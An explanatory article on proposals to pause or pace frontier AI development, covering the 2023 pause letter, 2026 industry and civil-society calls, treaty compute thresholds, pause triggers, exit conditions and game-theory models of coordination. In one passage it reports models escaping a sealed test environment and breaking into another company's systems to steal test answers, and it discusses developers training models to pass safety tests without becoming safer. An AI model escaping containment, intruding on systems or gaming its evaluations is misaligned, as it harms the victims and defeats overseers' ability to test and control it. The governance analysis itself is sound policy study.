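# Pausing frontier AI development: what it would require and how it differs from investment-based governance

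## Background: whether to build it yet, and who should own it

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary stop to advances in the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). It ends on a date set by its parties, or once they meet conditions they stated beforehand. Campaigners have called for a pause since 2023, and by 2026 many employees of the AI companies, including some founders, wanted at least the means to slow down. Advocates of investment-based governance instead assume that companies will keep building more capable AI, and ask who should own and control those companies.

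Whether and when anyone may build more capable AI is a separate question from who owns the projects that build it, and therefore who directs them and collects the money. A six-month pause would not change who owns the projects, and selling shares to the whole world would not by itself delay development. The questions are easy to confuse because both involve the same few companies, which is a result of how developers make these systems.

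### How computing power becomes capability

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A general-purpose model can write an essay, debug a program and describe a photograph, whereas a chess engine only plays chess. The frontier moves. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring and is far behind it now. The term has no precise, agreed definition. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used it for the largest and potentially riskiest models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses it for "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. That is clear enough for conversation, but a treaty would need a more precise definition.

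A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, which Bengio and colleagues call pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The finished model's rules are in the weights, not written by hand, which is a large part of why developers cannot simply inspect a new model to learn what it will be able to do. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by having it produce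 long intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes extra computing power each time.

Compute is the computing power that all this uses. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and such models have so far done better across a wide range of tasks. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. Together, these trends make effective compute grow between tenfold and thirtyfold a year. A rule freezing the size of training runs would not stop the gains from better algorithms.

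Bengio and colleagues put the compute for one frontier training run at about $500 million, and cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Few organisations can find that kind of money, so a pause is conceivable because it would need to involve only a few of them. The cost also makes ownership important, since most of the money has to come from investors, who expect something in return.

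### AGI, alignment and AI that builds AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. The second bar looks lower, since no single adult is good at almost everything that humans do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

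Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that a system's behaviour may diverge from what its developers meant in ways that appear only once it has more autonomy or capability. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a fit with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans might be developers, users or society as a whole. The difference matters because a model that did exactly what its developer wanted would leave everyone else dependent on that developer's intentions, and technical work on alignment cannot settle who the developer should be.

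Much of the alarm of 2026 is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and improving AI systems. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors with little or no human input, each generation perhaps arriving faster than the last. In an earlier pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. By mid-2026, the view inside the companies was more urgent. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. It says the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict, but warns of a real risk that capabilities would outrun anyone's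 ability to understand or control the systems.

### Pauses, slowdowns and bans

A pause stops advances at the frontier and is meant to be temporary. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the plainest example. This open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all laboratories not to train systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

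A slowdown, or pacing, limits how fast the frontier moves without stopping it. For example, developers could agree to let their largest training runs only double in size each year, when the trend has been fivefold growth. OpenAI suggested a similar limit before the 2023 letter, which quoted the company as saying that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models.

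A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, such as a law forbidding anyone ever to build superintelligence.

The labels people give their proposals are a poor guide to whether they want a temporary pause or a permanent ban. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute argued that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and its examples included human cloning and eugenics, although nobody intends to resume eugenics. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition", but governments could lift it given strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement therefore proposes a conditional pause on one kind of AI. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) calls it a halt, a pause and a moratorium within a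 few lines.

Taking a finished model off the market is also different from pausing development, because it does not in itself stop a company from training the next model. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, suspended customer access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

Pauses also differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer or state stops. For example, OpenAI has pledged in its safety policy that if one of its systems reaches the risk level it calls "critical", it will pause development until it can build better controls. In a coordinated pause, several developers or states stop on the same terms, as they would have if every laboratory had accepted the 2023 letter's limit. This distinction causes most of the difficulty in the subject, because a company that stops alone risks losing its lead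 to a less cautious rival.

### Governing through ownership

Investment-based governance allocates control over AGI, and the gains from it, through shares in the projects that build it. The machinery is ordinary company law. A shareholder has a claim on part of the profits and usually a vote on who sits on the board, so if people and funds in many countries hold shares in an AGI company, many countries have a stake in what it earns and some say in how its managers run it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the fullest version in 2025 under the name "open global investment", or OGI, in which AGI companies are widely open to international shareholders and answer to the government of the country where they are legally based. Development goes ahead throughout. (Bostrom is no stranger to the other camp, incidentally: the authors of the 2023 letter cited his book *Superintelligence* among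 their references.)

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The Future of Life Institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments" on 22 March 2023, and the letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months that included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter stated that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general, and that researchers should spend the time making existing systems safer and more reliable. Meanwhile, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle liability for harm. This was a lot to do in six months, even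 if the pause could run longer. The letter also did not specify how to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4.

No laboratory paused, and some signatories had never expected one to. Elon Musk told a technology conference that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" but had wanted to put his view on record, Fortune (2023) reported. In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, objected that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China. By September, Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, told Axios that a planned British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" development.

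The letter plainly failed as a request to companies. A year after it, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up. He could point to a good deal of government activity, including an American executive order on sharing safety tests, a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. He did not claim that the letter caused any of this, and it would be hard to show that it did.

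The idea of a pause came back in 2026, this time from inside the industry. Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement on 4 June. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replied that three years had passed since the first letter and humans were still around. That is a fair response to the more extreme predictions of 2023, but a weaker argument against a pause, because the letter was about systems that nobody had yet built. Evidence for the letter's concerns came the following month, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the open internet. They had then broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

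*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a few days later, on 28 July 2026. It makes one request, which is narrower than much of the talk around it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that such tools do not yet exist, that the world may need the option to gain time, and that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They do not ask any company to stop, or even to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

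The names are what made it news. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so, and the published total is 1,386, all from employees of frontier AI companies. The *Pacing the Frontier* list includes:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI
- Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind
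- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines

OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company, in a message that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped word the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A cynic could observe that asking for tools commits the supporters to very little, and that none of these companies changed its plans by endorsing the statement.

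The signatories did not all want the same thing. In comments published alongside the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival required coordination to slow it down. Schulman was milder. He valued the statement for establishing common knowledge and hoped that laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government got involved. Sutskever warned that such mechanisms would work only internationally and that implementing them badly could make matters worse.

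In September Amodei went further and called on the companies to coordinate an actual slowdown, and Musk and Altman publicly supported the call (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026).

Civil-society groups went much further on 29 September 2026, demanding an immediate worldwide moratorium on building, releasing or selling frontier AI. The "60+" in the title of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* counts organisations and individual experts together. The full text, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. Because this definition depends on danger rather than on being ahead of the field, it could cover models already on sale, which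 companies would then have to withdraw. The 2023 letter would have left existing models in use. The groups' grievances are also broader, ranging from existential risk to fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs.

The moratorium would last until five conditions were met. First, independent assessors would have to certify advanced models against internationally agreed standards before release. Second, companies would have to disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. Third, they would have to keep checking for human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for their executives. Fourth, governments would have to prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including those whose recursive self-improvement could outrun containment. This condition is unusual because it requires a ban on some systems before the rest of frontier development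 can resume. Fifth, AI in critical sectors such as health and finance would have to be strictly controlled.

The groups addressed investors as well as governments and companies. They want investors to suspend financing for frontier AI, disclose their exposure to it, and use their leverage to make the companies in their portfolios stop developing it. This links the question of who owns the companies to the question of whether they should build at all, because shareholders would help stop development.

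## Deciding what stops, what triggers it and what ends it

The groups that demanded a moratorium in September 2026 stated what would end it. Anthropic had been less definite in June, when it revived the idea of a pause. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others have stopped. They also say that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

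Anthropic also writes in the essay that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if verification systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This pledge commits the company to very little for now, because nobody has built such systems and one uncooperative rival could release Anthropic from it. Favaro and Clark do not put more faith in a laboratory stopping alone because, although any laboratory could do it immediately, the main effect would be to change who leads.

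The National University of Singapore (NUS) published a commentary criticizing Anthropic for raising these questions without answering any of them, and arguing that without exit criteria "a pause is merely a deferral". The criticism is fair, but others have proposed answers, some of which specify the number of FLOP. They also had to decide which activity stops and at what level of capability, two questions missing from Anthropic's list.

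### What stops

A pause could apply to large training runs, to dangerous models, to automated AI research or to the production of chips.

The most detailed proposal limits training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The draft sorts training runs by size:

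- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, member states ban training.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers need no approval.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, member states ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

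Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week at full speed to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10<sup>24</sup> in less than three hours. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

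Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they say that nobody can confidently predict this before training. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP beforehand, so a FLOP limit can stop the run before it starts. However, the limit does not account for better algorithms, which produce the same capabilities with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP five years from now would match one that takes 3<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> today, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is on the scale of the largest runs of 2025. The draft therefore also restricts research into algorithms. A training limit also does not count the compute that a finished model uses to reason before it answers.

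A capability threshold would instead prohibit any model that could, say, help an amateur make a biological weapon, however little compute went into it. That would cover the small, efficient models that a FLOP limit misses. But a developer has to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, and by then a dangerous model already exists and its weights can be stolen. Scher and colleagues point out that governments would then have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

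A pause could cover only automated AI research, which is what most worries many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that research is hard to define. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would halt most of the company's work, while a rule against fully automated research would not yet halt any of it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists which activities to restrict as an open question. Regulators might limit research above a certain speed or research aimed at particular capabilities. They would also struggle to detect such research, because AI companies disclose most of the relevant information voluntarily or not at all.

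Stopping chip production would limit everyone's future computing power, including that of a developer who planned to cheat. It would not affect chips already in data centres, and it would make existing AI scarcer for hospitals and small businesses that have no part in frontier development. But a pause that allows chip production to continue weakens over time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper from November 2026, points out that computing power keeps growing even while everyone complies, so a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. Scher and colleagues would let production continue under surveillance, but admit that this may leave too little warning of a violation. If countries instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

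### The level at which development freezes

The simplest freeze holds each developer at its current level. The leader would probably like this because it would keep its lead. A company six months behind would stay six months behind for as long as the pause lasted, so it would have good reason to refuse. Letting the laggards catch up would remove that grievance, but some companies would then keep training during the pause. Inspectors would have to distinguish a company that is catching up from one that is about to overtake, and more organisations would end up holding the most capable models. Anthropic asks for everyone to stop "under the same conditions" but does not specify which of these approaches it means.

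A common ceiling can also be set well above or below the present frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, but would pause only in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the frontier, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. They chose this limit partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Their precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the signatories had to scrap dozens of warships, although existing AI models would stay in use under their proposal. They acknowledge that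 the United States would give up its technological lead.

Another way to choose the permitted level is to start from how much warning the other parties need. This idea borrows from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country's breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for a bomb, to at least a year. In an AI pause, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted level to a gravely dangerous one, at which a system could recursively improve itself or help someone release a deadly new virus. The parties would set the ceiling low enough for inspectors to catch a violator well before it reached the dangerous level.

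The comparison with uranium is imperfect because a capable AI model helps its owners build the next one, while having half the uranium for a bomb does not help to enrich the other half. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger should therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A ceiling that permits only safe models could still leave too little warning. This is the best argument for setting the ceiling by breakout time instead of by whether the permitted models are dangerous.

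The proposed target for breakout time is two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are poor. If an estimate were badly wrong, a three-year target might still leave one year, but a one-year target might leave only four months. The parties could reach the same breakout time in different ways, for example by allowing a stronger model but half as many chips. They could also adjust the ceiling. For example, if somebody leaked a much more efficient training method, the body in charge would lower it and might order developers to delete the weights of their best models.

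Nobody can measure breakout time for AI. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges, weigh uranium and use physics to calculate how long the remaining enrichment would take. The equivalent for AI is a forecast of research progress, on which experts disagree by years. The target may also be out of reach already. If full recursive self-improvement is only a year or two away at the current pace, today's best models leave too little breakout time, and a pause would have to begin by destroying some of them or taking away many of the chips. Nobody could delete models whose weights are already public, because people all over the world have copies.

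### What triggers a pause

A date is the simplest trigger because it requires no measurement and companies can't game it, but it may fall well before or after the danger arises. Plan A ties its date to a level of capability, which works only if AI reaches that level at that time. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin as soon as governments can agree on it. They argue that the field can't reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so waiting for the right moment risks missing it.

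A failed test is a more discriminating trigger. The fullest treatment dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one developer's bad result stops others as well. They were writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
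2. Each time a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, and does not release them. It also restricts access to similar models that are already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, perhaps by cutting its connection to the internet, and finds out why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and adds controls on its use.
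5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the threshold that started the pause, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

A model fails such a test if it can do something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett deliberately leave open how dangerous is too dangerous, which models count as "similar" and which research counts as "related". A real dispute would be over these terms. In a survey they cite of 51 experts, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong agreement, but experts could agree that laboratories should pause at "sufficiently" dangerous capabilities while disagreeing about which capabilities qualify.

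The scheme also gives developers reasons to cheat. A company could train its model to pass the tests without making it safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this harder with secret test questions and long examinations involving people. A leading developer might report a false alarm to hold back its rivals, and one that is behind might want a pause so it could catch up. Even honest safety work can cause problems, because some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable.

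Companies' own policies are often vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy on pausing development at 25%. The company had promised to "pause development when necessary" without saying precisely what would make a pause necessary.

Evidence of self-improvement could also be a trigger, but Anthropic's essay shows that this evidence is hard to interpret. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Favaro and Clark say almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the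 models did better only about 20% of the time, and either figure could be used to argue for or against a pause.

The trends are no easier to agree on. Favaro and Clark say that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every four months, while IFP uses seven months. If the parties set the trigger at tasks that take a person a month, or roughly 160 working hours, models starting from the 12-hour tasks that Claude managed in early 2026 would reach it in about 15 months on the faster trend and 26 on the slower one. IFP also found that Anthropic's measurements suggested a new, higher trend in capabilities, while those of the independent research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A treaty that named "accelerating progress" as its trigger without specifying a measurement would have left the parties arguing that summer over whether to pause.

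### What ends it

Scher and colleagues give their treaty unlimited duration. They leave the exact terms for lifting it open, but suggest four conditions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution

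World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power before they lifted the ban. Scher and colleagues expect that all this could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough.

These conditions are sensible but demanding, and the alignment ones are partly circular. Researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while studying only much weaker systems, since the treaty forbids systems closer to it. A sceptic could always say that the evidence did not apply to superintelligence. Changing the treaty would also require agreement between the United States and China, so either country could prolong the ban by refusing. A member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it would have to give up its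 large chip clusters and would remain exposed to the treaty's enforcement measures.

The MIRI researchers also describe how governments might get there. They present this as one hypothetical path through six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
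2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems every year, and announce major training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

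The limits on training do not bind until the fourth stage. That makes the early stages much easier to accept, and some of their measures, such as direct lines of communication between officials, are useful even if no treaty follows. However, frontier AI keeps advancing during those stages, and Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and a treaty will become harder to verify the longer governments wait.

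A fixed period prevents a pause from lasting forever, but development resumes whether or not anyone has used the time well. Plan A would restart development in 2040. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends stopping development for a fixed period and setting up a new organisation at the start to specify the conditions for safe development afterwards. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. It is reasonable to leave the hardest question, what those conditions should be, until there is more evidence, but countries would be signing up without knowing what they would have to meet before development could resume.

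The rule for ending a pause determines what happens if the parties cannot agree. With a fixed end date, development resumes by default, so those who want to stay stopped have to persuade everyone else. If the pause ends only on agreed conditions, it continues until those who want to restart persuade the others. A cautious government and an ambitious one could therefore both support "a pause" but want opposite rules for ending it.

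### Who decides, when a model fails

Suppose a laboratory tests a half-trained model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer systems without help, while several competitors are training similar models. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme for what the laboratory and its competitors must do next. The versions differ mainly in who has authority over the companies. The table compares them with the MIRI draft.

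| Arrangement | The laboratory | Its rivals | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Stops if it chooses to | Face public pressure to stop | Each company for itself |
| Pausing agreement | Must stop and notify the other signatories | Signatories must stop similar work | The signatories together |
| Mutual auditor | Must stop when the auditor reports a failure | Must stop if they use the same auditor | The auditor |
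| Legal requirement | Must stop and notify a regulator | Hear from the regulator, which asks them to stop similar work | The regulator, advised by the auditor |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | Could not train above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; must stop a smaller run if ordered | Must stop if the order covers that class of runs | The treaty's technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

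Something close to the voluntary version happened in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim than finding that it had them. Accounts differ on what the company's policy then required. Fortune (2026) reported a commitment to pause development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

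OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold longer because the company said it wanted more evidence of alignment first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI later wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. The company had run the tests, written those requirements and decided when to resume, and it was also rewriting the policy that had set the threshold.

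OpenAI's pause did not require any other developer to stop. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may well have been right. But under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, any company with a model similar to Astra would also have had to stop, and someone would have had to decide whether Anthropic's models were similar. Anthropic's June pledge would not have helped, because it depends on other developers verifiably stopping.

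Under a pausing agreement, the laboratory in the example has less freedom because it has signed a contract that requires outside testing and has an independent arbitrator settle disputes. It could still decide that continuing was worth the penalty. A contract between competitors to stop work may also break antitrust law.

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising because it looks achievable and the same people apply the same tests to every company. If each company hired its own auditor, agreeing on what counts as a failure would be harder. The mutual auditor's access to the models also helps it monitor compliance. However, a company would have to trust the auditor a great deal, because it might lose billions of dollars on the auditor's judgement. The tests are also risky, since an auditor has to try to make a model behave dangerously to see whether it can.

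They think the law should eventually require pauses, on the democratic ground that private companies should not be the only ones to decide when a model seriously threatens the public. But laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them. A national regulator also has little power over competitors abroad.

Governments can already restrict one company's model based on what they found in another's. Fortune (2026) reported in July that US officials had found capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. OpenAI had to delay the full launch and divide access into tiers. The officials made the judgement of similarity that Alaga and Schuett leave open, but they used it to restrict a release rather than to stop training.

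In the MIRI version, the laboratory would never have begun a frontier-sized run. If the failure turned up in a smaller run, the treaty's technical body could halt that run or every run of its kind across the member states. If delay posed a security risk, the body's head could also immediately lower the FLOP limits for up to 30 days. The United States and China would both have to approve keeping them lower after that. This is the fastest and broadest response of the five, and it gives two governments a great deal of power over everyone else's research.

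### Pacing research without stopping it

IFP accepted part of the case made by *Pacing the Frontier*. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, though how much this would speed up progress is uncertain. It considered the risks plausible but hard to evaluate: attacks advancing faster than defences, loss of control over models, and a company gaining too much power from systems that only it can use. It concluded that whether pacing is the right response depends on the details, which the employees' statement did not supply.

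IFP's own version is a kind of if-then rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Department of Commerce, would develop guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research. Crossing a threshold would prompt officials and companies to consider moving researchers and chips to other work, which could include making existing AI more widely available, safety research, or defences against attacks. IFP thinks the evidence so far justifies preparing for this step but not taking it.

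In the example, the laboratory might have to take people and chips off the automated research that produced the dangerous model, while its data centres kept serving customers. Its rivals would face the same thresholds but would not have to stop because of its result. This is far less restrictive than the other arrangements. IFP says that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so its version of pacing need not be a slowdown in the ordinary sense.

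The gentleness is partly deliberate, because IFP wants policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, let existing AI keep spreading, and do little harm if the danger never comes. It also wants to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. A broad ban on new data centres, which IFP calls potentially draconian, would fail several of these tests.

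IFP also makes a shrewd political argument for thresholds. Much of the disagreement about pacing comes from different predictions about how fast automated research can go. People who think an explosion of progress is impossible lose little by agreeing to act if one begins, and their agreement gives people who fear one a commitment in advance. But the two sides would still have to agree on what to measure, and IFP's proposed guidelines would not bind a company that disputed the measurement.

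## Getting competing companies to stop together

A company with a close rival has good reason to dispute any measurement that would require it to stop. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can be used to state that reason exactly.

### Two laboratories, two tables

Suppose laboratories A and B are both close to building a dangerous model. Each must decide whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means an outcome the laboratory prefers, considering money, influence and safety together.

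| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each laboratory would gain by breaking them. Perfect verification doesn't either, since A would still gain by racing after watching B switch off its data centres.

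A penalty could solve it. Racing beats stopping by 1 whatever the other laboratory does, so a penalty worth more than 1 makes stopping the better choice if it is certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty must be worth more than 4.

Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other. If A breaks the deal and B responds by racing in every later round, A gains 1 once and then loses 2 per round. If each round has a one-in-three chance of being followed by another, A can expect an average of 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 a later round. Its expected loss is therefore 2 × 1/2 = 1, which cancels the gain. If the chance is any higher, A does better to keep the deal. But a laboratory that expects recursive self-improvement to give the winner a permanent lead may think there will be no later round.

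Now suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a laboratory with no competitors left might still fail to control what it builds.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stops, A now prefers to stop too, because 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, one where both stop and one where both race. If *p* is the chance that B stops, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so stopping is better when *p* is more than one half. Verification may therefore be sufficient, without any power to punish B, because A only needs enough evidence that B has probably stopped.

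Stopping together is harder with more companies. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of stopping, and A gets nothing if it stops while any of them races. The chance that all four stop is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, so A should race. Evidence that would convince two companies to stop might therefore not be enough to convince five.

### Which game the companies are playing

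Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any company that slows alone risks losing. Both tables fit that description, but they differ in what a company gains by racing after its rivals have stopped, and the evidence about that gain conflicts.

The companies mostly talk as if they were in an assurance game. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same is what a player in that game would offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face a swarm, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that expects this from the next models should see little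 appeal in being the only one to build them.

However, companies may expect the danger to come only from other companies' models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that each laboratory might believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it should keep going. Such a laboratory would expect to take the prize by racing alone while avoiding most of the danger, which moves its payoff for racing alone from 2 back towards 4.

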